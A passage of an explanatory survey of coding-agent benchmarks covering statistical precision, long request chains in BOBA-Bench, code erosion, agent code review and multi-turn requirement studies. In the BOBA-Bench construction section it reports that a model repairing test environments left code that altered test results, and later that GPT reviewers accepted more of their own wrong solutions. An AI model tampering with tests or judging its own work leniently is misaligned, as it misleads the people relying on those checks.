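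In May 2026, none of the nine models tested on ProgramBench passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. In 98% of the runs, the agent stopped before reaching the time or step limit, so longer limits would probably not have helped much. Stronger models have appeared since, and researchers now use ProgramBench to compare ways of organising them. In October, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of GPT-5.6 agents scored higher on it than a single agent, at three to seven times the cost.

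Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a smaller set of 24 rebuilding tasks, was published in April 2026 with the subtitle "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". A month later, the score on ProgramBench was zero. Together, these results suggest how much a benchmark's outcome depends on which programs its builders pick and how they define success.

### What a small set of tasks costs in precision

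An agent's score on 48 tasks is an estimate of how it would do on all the similar tasks that the builders might have chosen. The Wilson interval gives a range for that underlying rate. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. At p = 0.5 this simplifies to

0.5 ± z / (2·√(n + z²))

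The margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (1.96 / (2·√503.84)), 13.6 points for the 48 tasks of SWE-EVO (1.96 / (2·√51.84)), and about 20 points for a set of 20 tasks. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many tasks.

The simpler formula found in most textbooks, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For the models that solved none of ProgramBench's 200 programs, it gives a margin of zero, which would imply that no such task could ever be solved. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%.

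Le and colleagues apply it to their own scores. GPT-5.4's score of 25% has an interval from 14.9% to 38.8%, which overlaps widely with the interval from 10.2% to 31.9% around a score of 18.75%. They therefore advise against drawing conclusions from small differences in rank. GPT-5.2's drop from 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 22.9% on SWE-EVO is far outside any such margin. A small benchmark can thus show that large tasks are much harder for an agent, but not which of two similar agents is better at them.

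Running each task several times only partly makes up for having few tasks. SWE-Marathon calculates its error bars as if 100 attempts by one agent were 100 independent trials, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points at a score of 30%. But the agent made those 100 attempts on only 20 tasks, five on each. If it always solved or always failed each task, the repeat attempts would add no information, and the standard error would be 10.2 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

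The intervals also assume that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project tend to be similar. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, and SWE-EVO draws heavily on one of its seven projects. DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 repositories, so its margin of error is probably more accurate than SWE-EVO's.

### Whether more lines make a task harder

Within a benchmark, larger tasks are usually harder. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 passed fewer tests on FeatureBench tasks that required more code. In SWE-EVO, the releases that no agent completed combined an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest. The SWE-EVO comparison needs some caution because Le and colleagues count about 64% of the tasks as unsolved by every system, which is impossible if one system solved 39.6%. The grouping probably predates some of the results.

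Some of this effect comes from the grader. FeatureBench tasks have an average of 63 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 9 for SWE-bench. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 9 tests 91% of the time and all 63 only 53% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but a grader that requires every test to pass will still make a long task look harder, even if its individual parts are no harder than those of a short one.

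Patch length is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing benchmarks. Commit0 has by far the longest reference patches in the table, yet Samway and colleagues describe its 16-library subset, Commit0-Lite, as nearly saturated. They suspect that models trained on these public libraries. Commit0 agents also receive the unit tests, and an experiment in FeatureBench suggests that this makes tasks much easier. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents the tests on a subset of 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex went from solving 20% to 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 10% to 60%. The amount of code to write was the same, but the agents could see exactly what the code had to do and check it before submitting.

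The reference patch may also overstate how much code a task needs. Among the ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median solution had 1,173 lines, while the median original program had 3,068. Some of the difference is due to missing functionality, since none of these solutions was complete.

Samway and colleagues studied teams of agents on two benchmarks that both ask for a complete piece of software. On ProgramBench, extra agents helped most when they explored the original program and planned before any agent wrote code. On Commit0-Lite, where the layout already supplies the plan, they helped most with writing the code. Two benchmarks that ask for a complete piece of software can therefore test quite different skills, and a benchmark builder should decide which skill matters before looking for tasks with a certain number of lines.

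### What partial credit reveals and hides

The larger the task, the more useful work all-or-nothing grading can miss. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) therefore grades subtasks separately, so an agent gets credit for progress it makes before failing. LongCLI-Bench also scores each step. For most agents, the most common result was the lowest band, with under 30% of the required steps completed, which a pass rate would not have shown.

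Partial scores are much higher than resolve rates. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed an average of 43% of FeatureBench's fail-to-pass tests but fully solved only 11% of the tasks. The average gives every test the same weight, but several tests may check one easy function while a single test checks whether the parts work together, so the agent didn't necessarily do 43% of the work. Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed isn't a reliable measure of how much of a program works. They recommend using it only to compare models.

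Averages are especially misleading for regressions. In LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 kept an average of 99.1% of the existing checks passing, but it kept all of them passing in only 78.3% of its attempts. A user would notice that it broke something in more than one attempt in five.

SWE-EVO's Fix Rate is meant to give partial credit without hiding this kind of damage. It is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An agent that fixes 60 of 80 failing tests scores 0.75 if all the old tests still pass and 0 if one breaks. In OpenHands, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each solved one of the 48 tasks, but their Fix Rates were 4.65% and 2.08%. The second figure equals the resolve rate, so gpt-oss-120b earned no partial credit on the other 47 tasks. The rule is severe on large releases, where an average of 793 old tests can each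 reduce the score to zero, and Le and colleagues suggest reporting progress and regressions separately for diagnosis.

### Large tasks still leave out the user

Making a benchmark's tasks larger does not by itself make them more like developers' sessions with coding agents. To make a 790-line change gradable, FeatureBench includes decisions made in advance that take thousands of words to describe. An agent that does well on it has shown that it can carry out a detailed plan, but Tang and colleagues found that developers tend to work out the details as they go.

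Cutting detail from the task description solves only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues removed the function names and signatures from 30 tasks, and the scores fell from 20.0% to 16.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex and from 10.0% to 3.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. They call this a marked decline, but the drops amount to one task and two tasks respectively. More importantly, the agent still had nobody to ask. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program in ProgramBench to questioning a product manager. The comparison holds for finding out what a command should do, but unlike the program, a product manager can be unsure or change the requirements after seeing the result.

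Feng and colleagues measured how much human help improves an agent's results. With a plan written by a person, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.3% of the LongCLI-Bench tasks, up from 16.7%. It did equally well when it could ask a person for guidance up to three times per task, and solved 61.7% with both kinds of help. When it could try again with feedback from the tests, it solved 55.0%. With only 20 tasks, the differences among these four assisted scores are too small to be meaningful, but the jump from 16.7% is too large to be chance. An agent's score when working alone on a large task may therefore poorly predict how well it does with a developer who checks in occasionally.

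A large single-turn task is a fair test of work that has a complete specification, such as translating a library into another language or implementing a published file format, as one SWE-Marathon task requires. For most other large jobs, benchmark builders can reach a similar size by breaking the work into requests. The series of 20 requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark adds up to about 8,200 changed lines, roughly ten times a FeatureBench task, but each request is small enough to describe and test.

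## Testing a long series of requests on one codebase

Splitting a large job into a series of requests makes the pieces easier to test, and it also makes the agent build on its own earlier code. A mistake the agent makes on the third request may still be there when it begins the tenth. SWE-bench doesn't test this, because it starts every task from code that human developers wrote and discards the agent's patch after grading. BOBA-Bench, by Cuadron and Gupta, tests what happens over a series of requests when no user comments on the work and nobody checks it along the way. It consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

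### How BOBA-Bench makes a chain

A script goes through a project's commits in date order and groups consecutive ones until the group changes both the tests and the source code. The group becomes a request if the developers' new tests include at least one fail-to-pass test. Otherwise the script merges the group into the next one, so each request starts where the previous one ended.

A Claude model writes the specification for each request from the commit messages, the linked issues and the new tests, but it doesn't get the developers' solution. It must describe exactly the behaviour the tests require and name the functions they call, without mentioning the tests. The median specification has 493 words, and the median reference solution changes 73 lines.

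A model writing a specification can easily leave out something the tests require. To find such gaps, Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each request eight times, starting from the developers' code, then gave GPT-5.6 the ones Opus never solved. Together, the two models solved 78% of the specifications now in the benchmark. Neither solved another 20%, which stayed in because the developers' own code passes the tests and other models found the text adequate. Models from three companies also checked every specification against its tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a specification only if all three accepted it, and nearly a quarter needed rewriting first.

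Twenty consecutive requests count as a chain if the developers' patches pass every hidden test at every step, in an offline environment with fixed package versions. GPT-5.6 repaired many of the environments that failed this check, but an audit found that some of the repaired environments contained code that altered test results. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 32 environments and moved grading to a separate container. Of 439 candidate chains, 280 remained after all checks.

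Each request opens a new conversation that contains only that request's specification. The agent gets the repository as it left it after the previous request, and can edit files and run code before submitting. The grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that the developers later changed. The agent doesn't learn the result or that the requests form a series, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A silent miss is a request that the agent submits as done although the request's own hidden tests fail.

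### Results for ten models

Each model attempted every chain eight times. On average, the ten models completed 51% of chains, meaning the project passed every hidden test after the last request. In about 39% of attempts, the agent also got each request right at its own step and never broke anything that had worked. These are the clean chains in the table.

| Model | Chains completed | Clean chains | Chains with a regression | Requests completed |
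|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
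| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

The seven models from GPT-6 Astra to Kimi K3 scored too close together to rank reliably. The harness doesn't explain the low scores, since none of the three other harnesses Cuadron and Gupta tried raised chain completion for any of the four models they tested.

### What each success rate counts

The headline comparison is between 51% of chains and 95% of requests "taken one at a time". Cuadron and Gupta don't identify the measurement behind the 95%, but two of their results are close to it. When a request starts from the developers' own code, the ten models complete 94.5% of requests on average. When it starts from the agent's code and nothing has gone wrong in the chain so far, they fail 3% to 6% of the time, an average success rate of about 95.5%.

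The rates of 66% to 84% in the last column cover all requests, including those that come after a failure. A request counts as complete only if the agent passes that request's tests and any tests still failing from earlier requests, without being told that anything is broken. One early failure can therefore make every later request count as incomplete. Of the 55,545 requests graded in the models' first attempts, 73% ended with every test passing, 8.6% had a new failure, and 18.3% were incomplete only because of an old one. Most of the gap between 95% and the last column comes from counting the same failures repeatedly.

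A chain stays clean only if all 20 requests do. With a failure rate of h per request, the expected share of clean chains is

(1 − h)^20

For the average success rate of 95.5%, this formula gives 0.955^20, or about 0.40, close to the 39% observed. It also works for individual models. Claude Opus 5.5 fails about 2.8% of requests while a chain is clean, so the formula predicts 56.8% clean chains, and 55.7% of its first attempts were clean. For Claude Opus 4.8, the prediction is 28.7% and the result was 27.5%. The formula slightly overestimates the share of clean chains for every model, partly because the failure rate isn't quite constant. For example, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rises from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five.

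The formula doesn't predict the 51%, because that figure depends only on the final state of the code. Across all first attempts, 38.5% of chains passed every test throughout, and another 12.9% broke at some point but passed everything by the end. The size of this second group depends on how often agents fix faults that nobody has pointed out. They eventually fixed the faults behind 27% of the failed tests, usually within one or two requests.

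The failures behind the 4.5% rate are concentrated in particular requests rather than spread randomly. At least one of eight attempts at a chain succeeded 71% of the time, but this figure would be over 99% if every chain had a 51% chance of success on each attempt. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the chains and all ten completed another 46. If failures were independent, there would be fewer than one chain of each kind on average. When two models both failed in the same chain, their first failure was at the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. A developer with mostly easy requests may therefore get much further than 0.955^20 suggests.

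### Who wrote the code and whether it was correct

Agents might do worse on chains of requests because their code is hard to extend or because they build on uncaught mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

To isolate the effect of who wrote the existing code, the study compared the same request on two versions of a project. Developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying each request until it passed. The earlier changes passed their tests in both versions. Across eleven models, success on the next request was about one percentage point lower on agent code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points. The comparison covers between 118 and 131 of the 140 projects for each model, and it may favour easier projects because the agent had to complete a series of requests before a project could be included.

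Uncaught mistakes had a much larger effect. After a silent miss, five models failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed. Some of this gap arises because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran three of the models on the same requests starting from the developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% of them from the developers' code and 25.0% from its own broken code. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% and 28.5%, and Fable 5 failed 13.1% and 21.8%, though the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance.

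The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run lowered the rate of new failures only from 8.6% to 8.3%. An agent that misreads a specification will probably write tests with the same misreading, and it can't run the hidden tests from earlier requests.

Those hidden tests matter because 44% of first failures included a regression. In 85% of these cases, the agent broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of all first failures, every test for the new request passed, so a benchmark that ran only those tests would have counted the work as correct.

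One regression occurred in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a Python function to change how it works. Two of them, "argument" and "option", registered a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were only one commit old and wrote that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that "argument" and "option" no longer registered anything when used alone, which broke two tests from request 8. Five of the ten models passed request 9 on their first attempt.

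Starting a fresh conversation for each request probably makes such regressions more common. In an earlier run, Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation open for the whole chain. Fable 5 passed every request at its own step in 66% of chains and GPT-6 Astra did so in 52%, compared with 36% for both when each request had its own conversation. They warn that the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable, and other settings also differed for Fable 5. Still, a developer who continues the same conversation may see fewer failures than the main results suggest.

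### Whether another agent can find the mistakes

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection of code. It presents the rise in SWE-bench scores, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, as the most direct evidence of their ability. Those scores measure how well agents write patches, and judging someone else's patch may be a different skill.

Cuadron and Gupta tested that skill with 1,090 wrong solutions from their chains, 109 by each model. They paired each one with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions without being told which model wrote each one, and could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting it. The models were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

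The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models caught more of them but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models were less strict with their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, catching at most 23% of wrong solutions and rejecting 8% of correct ones. If it reviewed 1,000 submissions and 86 were wrong, the average rate of new failures in the chains, it would catch about 20 of the 86 and also reject about 71 correct submissions. Nearly four out of five of its rejections would therefore be mistaken.

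The test was hard because every mistake in it was one that the agent that made it had missed. In practice, a reviewer would also see obvious errors and should catch more of those. But an agent that runs its own tests before submitting will already have removed many of the obvious errors, so the remaining ones may be similar to this sample.

### What one message from outside achieves

Someone who tries out a feature can often tell that it doesn't work without knowing why. To measure how much that information helps an agent, Cuadron and Gupta reran the chains, adding only an extra round after each failed request except the last. In that round, the agent started a new conversation with the failed request's specification and a message that external verification had failed. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

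The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The extra rounds also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. An agent starting a repair in a new conversation first has to work out what the earlier code was for.

Naming the failing tests in the message worked better than repeating a message without the names. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses after one round with the names. Without them, it repaired 16.8% after one round and 28.8% after four. GPT-6.1 repaired 37.1% after one round with the names and 14.4% after four rounds without them.

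The message in these experiments came from the hidden tests, so it was always right. Cuadron and Gupta also tried sending false alarms at random after correct work. When false alarms followed 10% of correctly completed requests, every model with finished results stayed within the margin of error of its completion without them. When they followed half, Claude Opus 5.5 lost everything it had gained from the true alarms.

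### How other benchmarks treat a failed step

Four other benchmarks make agents build on their own work. For *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues wrote 36 problems by hand, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts each problem from nothing and extends its program over three to eight checkpoints. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds support for more languages, searching by code structure, and automatic fixes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the commits of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has 155 upgrades in 12 chains, each upgrade going from one release of a Python package to the next. *SWE-CI* (2026) follows the commits of real repositories and scores code by whether later changes to it work.

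All of them let early mistakes affect later work, but they differ in what feedback the agent gets and how a failure affects the score. SlopCodeBench gives the agent no feedback. Its strict score requires a checkpoint to pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints too, so one mistake can reduce every later score to zero. A second score ignores the earlier tests, and a third ignores them too and counts only the tests for behaviour that the specification states explicitly. GPT-5.5, which had the best strict score of 15 models, got 14.8%, 28.1% and 66.8% on the three measures. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The gap between the second and third scores comes largely from edge cases that the agent has to infer, so these scores compare poorly with those from BOBA-Bench, whose specifications are supposed to cover everything the tests check.

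In SWE-Milestone, some milestones depend on others and become available when the agent has submitted the earlier ones, whether or not its code is right. The score for a milestone combines two rates. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision is

(fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

where "broken" is the number of previously passing tests that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). If an agent fixes all 17 tests for a milestone and breaks 17 others, its recall is 1, its precision is 18/35 or 0.51, and its score is 0.68.

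Models scored over 80% when they did each milestone separately on the developers' code. When they worked through the milestones in sequence on their own code, the best result was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The best rate of fully correct milestones was 13%. Deng and colleagues found that recall grew steadily through the sequence while precision levelled off, so the agents could still add features but broke more and more of what already worked. These models are no longer the newest, but the comparison is still useful because both conditions used the same milestones.

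This drop combines the effects of agent-written code and uncaught mistakes. BOBA-Bench's controls suggest that the mistakes matter more, but its projects are much smaller than some in SWE-Milestone, such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It is not yet known whether agent-written code remains almost as easy to build on in a project of that size.

SWE-Chain tells the agent about a failure only if the upgraded code can't run at all, for example because a file fails to load. The agent then gets one chance to fix it. Code that runs but behaves wrongly carries over to the next release. A regression counts only at the upgrade where a test stops passing, so an old mistake doesn't lower precision again at later releases. For Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model, the single fix raised the share of upgrade tests passed only from 58.3% to 60.8%, but it raised precision from 67.4% to 80.6%.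 Much of the apparent damage to existing features therefore came from code that failed to load, which a developer would notice immediately. Even after the fix, the model broke about one working test for every four upgrade tests it passed.

SWE-CI gives agents the most feedback. According to Deng and colleagues, a pair of agents works through the commits in their original order and can see the reference tests, so it can detect failures. *SWE-CI* still identifies regressions as a particular weakness across 20 models, so a lack of feedback is not the only reason agents break existing behaviour.

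### Whether the code gets worse

Code can pass every test and still become harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measure two signs of this. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight of

complexity · √(lines of code)

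where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, so that each added "if" raises it by one. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two functions of complexity 5 and 16 lines. The weights are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, with near-identical code for each of seven command-line options. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those repositories.

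Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times as fast in agent code as in human code, but this comparison is less convincing. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, whereas a commit in an established repository may change only a tiny part of it. It would be fairer to compare agents with human programmers working through the same checkpoints.

The level of erosion also depends heavily on the instructions. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than in the human repositories, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, but the average drop across three models was only 2.4 points. Code quality still usually declined over the checkpoints, but it started higher.

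These findings seem to conflict with BOBA-Bench, where verified agent code was almost as good a base for the next request as human code. Agents may be able to extend repetitive code without much trouble, which could explain the difference. SlopCodeBench agents also write the whole program, while BOBA-Bench starts from a human project. Neither benchmark tests whether a human developer can still understand the result, so someone who plans to maintain the code by hand has more reason to look at erosion and verbosity than someone who will leave further changes to agents.

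### Limits of BOBA-Bench

All the projects are in Python and most are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. About 73% of requests after the first in a chain use a function, class or file that an earlier request introduced, but only 29% use one from the request immediately before. In the median chain, the longest sequence of requests that depend on each other in this way has six links.

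A more serious concern is that models wrote and checked the specifications, and no human has yet reviewed them. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 look for the cause of each of the 4,787 failed requests in the first attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 then re-examined the cases in which GPT-5.6 had suspected the benchmark or found no cause, and attributed 795 failures, about 17% of the total, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. But for 96% of the failed requests, some model passed the same request in another attempt that started from correct code, so very few were impossible. A test may still require a choice that the specification leaves open and only some agents happen to make. If the 17% is roughly right, agents are somewhat more reliable over 20 requests than the 51% suggests.

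The hidden tests don't measure whether the result is what a user wanted. The specifications are far more complete than the short messages that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions, and they don't change in response to what the agent has produced. In the cleo chain, the two tests that GPT-5.6 broke in request 9 were still failing after request 20. A user who tried the "argument" decorator on its own after request 9 could have reported the problem before the agent did any more work.

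## Giving the requirements over several turns

Developers often leave details unsaid until they see what the agent has built. Researchers test whether this makes a task harder by giving a model the same requirements in one message and then over several, and comparing the scores. Some studies found a severe drop in scores, others found no measurable change, and in one case an expert user raised the score.

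### Cutting one instruction into pieces

The comparison began with models that only return text. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including HumanEval, into pieces that together contain the same information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message contains only the question of how long he will take to get ready for a snowball fight. A small language model then plays the user and chooses which fact to reveal next, with at most one in each message.

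A model that answers too soon can easily go wrong here. If the user first says only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, the model can answer three hours. If the user then adds that some snowballs melt, the model has to replace that answer with the correct one, five hours.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in three forms: the original, the pieces one by one, and the pieces as a list in a single message. The list is a control, because splitting an instruction changes its wording and might lose information. Across six kinds of task, performance fell 5% from the original with the list and 39% when the pieces came one by one. On the Python tasks, the average score was 72% with the original, 66% with the list and 51% with the pieces one by one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, the scores were 97%, 96% and 68%.

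The models could still do the tasks, but much less consistently. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction repeatedly and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores. When the instruction was spread over several turns, the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. In the transcripts, the models appeared to answer before they had the necessary information, keep relying on their earlier wrong answers, overlook messages from the middle of the conversation, and write long replies full of assumptions.

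Another test suggests that the model's earlier answers are a large part of the problem. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every requirement in one message and the model tried again. On four of the six kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, but the same model scored 91% when it saw only the list of requirements. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must account for the remaining 14 points.

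Researchers still disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to models misjudging what users intend, not to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training closed 75–100% of the gap on mathematics problems, which suggests that the weakness can be corrected. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded, and others only when it was spread over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

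A coding agent can reread the files and run the program after each message, which these chat models could not do. The chat models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents handle requirements given over several turns.

### A simulated developer who reviews the work

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison for coding agents on 75 tasks. It takes 25 each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of the SWE Atlas benchmark, selected for their complex instructions and several layers of requirements. It uses the original benchmarks' graders.

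In the multi-turn version, a language model plays the developer. This user simulator has the full task and reveals it gradually, imitating the "expert nitpicker" of the SWE-chat sessions. It starts with a vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. After each version of the code, it searches and reads the agent's files, then raises one problem at a time. It can't edit the code or run tests.

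In one task, on the networking library kcp-go, the simulator asked for a way to carry several data streams over one connection and left the design to the agent. Over the next five messages, the simulator corrected the function that creates a session, the configuration fields, the names of six counters and the method for opening a stream, and asked for a missing method. Each correction gave the exact form the tests required.

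The table shows the share of tasks solved. In the neutral version, the simulator has the same task but none of the nitpicker's instructions, and it gives the requirements when the agent asks.

| Model | One message | Neutral simulator | Demanding simulator, run by Opus 4.7 | Demanding simulator, run by GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
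| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Raghavendra and colleagues average the last two columns, which gives 26.7% for Opus 4.8 and 24.7% for GPT 5.5, about half of what each model solved from one message. The conversations also cost 2.1 to 3.5 times as much. The cost of an attempt by Opus 4.8 rose from $5.09 to $11.80.

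The one-message scores come from a single run, because runs are expensive. Opus 4.8 scored 50.7%, but by the Wilson interval its underlying rate could be about 40% to 62%. The interval for its average with the demanding simulator is 20% to 34%, so the drop is too large to explain by chance, as is GPT 5.5's. For the other three models the intervals overlap, and Sonnet 4.6's score hardly changed.

### Where Opus 4.8 lost its points

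Opus 4.8 solved 38 of the 75 tasks when given everything in one message, 22 with the neutral simulator, and 17 with the demanding simulator run by Opus 4.7. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurred with the neutral simulator, which did not try to hold anything back. In the neutral session that Raghavendra and colleagues reproduce, again for kcp-go, the simulator gave a full specification in its first message, approved the plan with one small note, and accepted the first version.

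Gradual disclosure can hardly explain a loss in a session like that. Other things changed along with the number of messages. The simulator reworded the requirements, and the agent had to write a plan, save each revision and use a special tool to talk to the user. Laban and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by also giving the pieces as a list in one message. SWE-Interact has no such control, so nobody can tell how much of the 21-point drop comes from rewording, from the new procedure or from the conversation itself.

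The further drop from 29.3% to 22.7% is five tasks. Changing the model behind the demanding simulator changed the result by six tasks. With GPT 5.5 in that role, conversations with Opus 4.8 had nearly 12 exchanges instead of 7, and Opus solved 30.7% of the tasks, slightly more than with the neutral simulator. Raghavendra and colleagues think this simulator gave more detailed criticism and passed on the requirements more completely. The Opus 4.8 scores are therefore no evidence that more turns are harmful in themselves, though the other agents show no consistent pattern.

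Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed attempts, allowing several labels for each. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings made up 14%, 12% were for requirements that the simulator had never stated, and the rest were regressions. Technical bugs also occur in single-turn work, so their share doesn't show how many the conversation caused.

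The unstated requirements are faults in the test. In one case, the user asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of allowed hosts. The hidden tests also called it without a list and expected a built-in default, which the user never mentioned. If unstated requirements alone caused 12% of Opus 4.8's failures, removing them would raise its average from 26.7% to about 35%. That would account for more than a third of the drop from 50.7%. This estimate is rough because the 12% is a share of labels, not of attempts.

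### The same text in three fixed messages

Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains tested gradual disclosure without a simulator. They had a language model divide each SWE-bench Pro task into three messages written in advance. The model had to keep every requirement, add none, and copy technical details such as names and code exactly. The agent also had to be able to act on each message when it arrived. Of the 731 public tasks, 700 passed these and other checks.

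Four models attempted all 700 tasks three times in each form, with the same simple harness. Splitting the task roughly doubled the cost but did not change the resolve rate consistently across models, and most changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Slinko and colleagues report only averages and ranges and did no significance tests, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. But a fall like the one in SWE-Interact would have been obvious, since even one run of 700 tasks has a margin of error of only about 3.7 points at a 50% score.

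On 64 tasks, they also ran the tests after each message. The share of tests passed rose steadily with each message, so the agents were writing useful code before they had seen the whole task. This early code apparently didn't cause problems later, perhaps because the later messages added to the earlier ones without contradicting them.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models on messages that do contradict each other. It rewrites 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks as scripts of up to seven turns, in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches from a related job, ending with the original task. The share of tasks solved fell from 86% to 80% for GPT 5.5, from 86% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 86% to 72% for Kimi K2.6, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. Each task is worth two percentage points, so GPT 5.5 solved three fewer tasks and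 Gemini one fewer.

Three models in that experiment fell to zero, including Grok 4.20, which had solved 84% of the original tasks. Tack and colleagues found that several agents used up their 100 tool calls per turn, almost all of them on searching and reading files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had a limit of 200 because they often reached 100. A score of zero may therefore reflect the limit more than an inability to follow a changing request. On the mathematics problems in the same study, GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5%, a much larger drop than in coding.

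### How much the user knows

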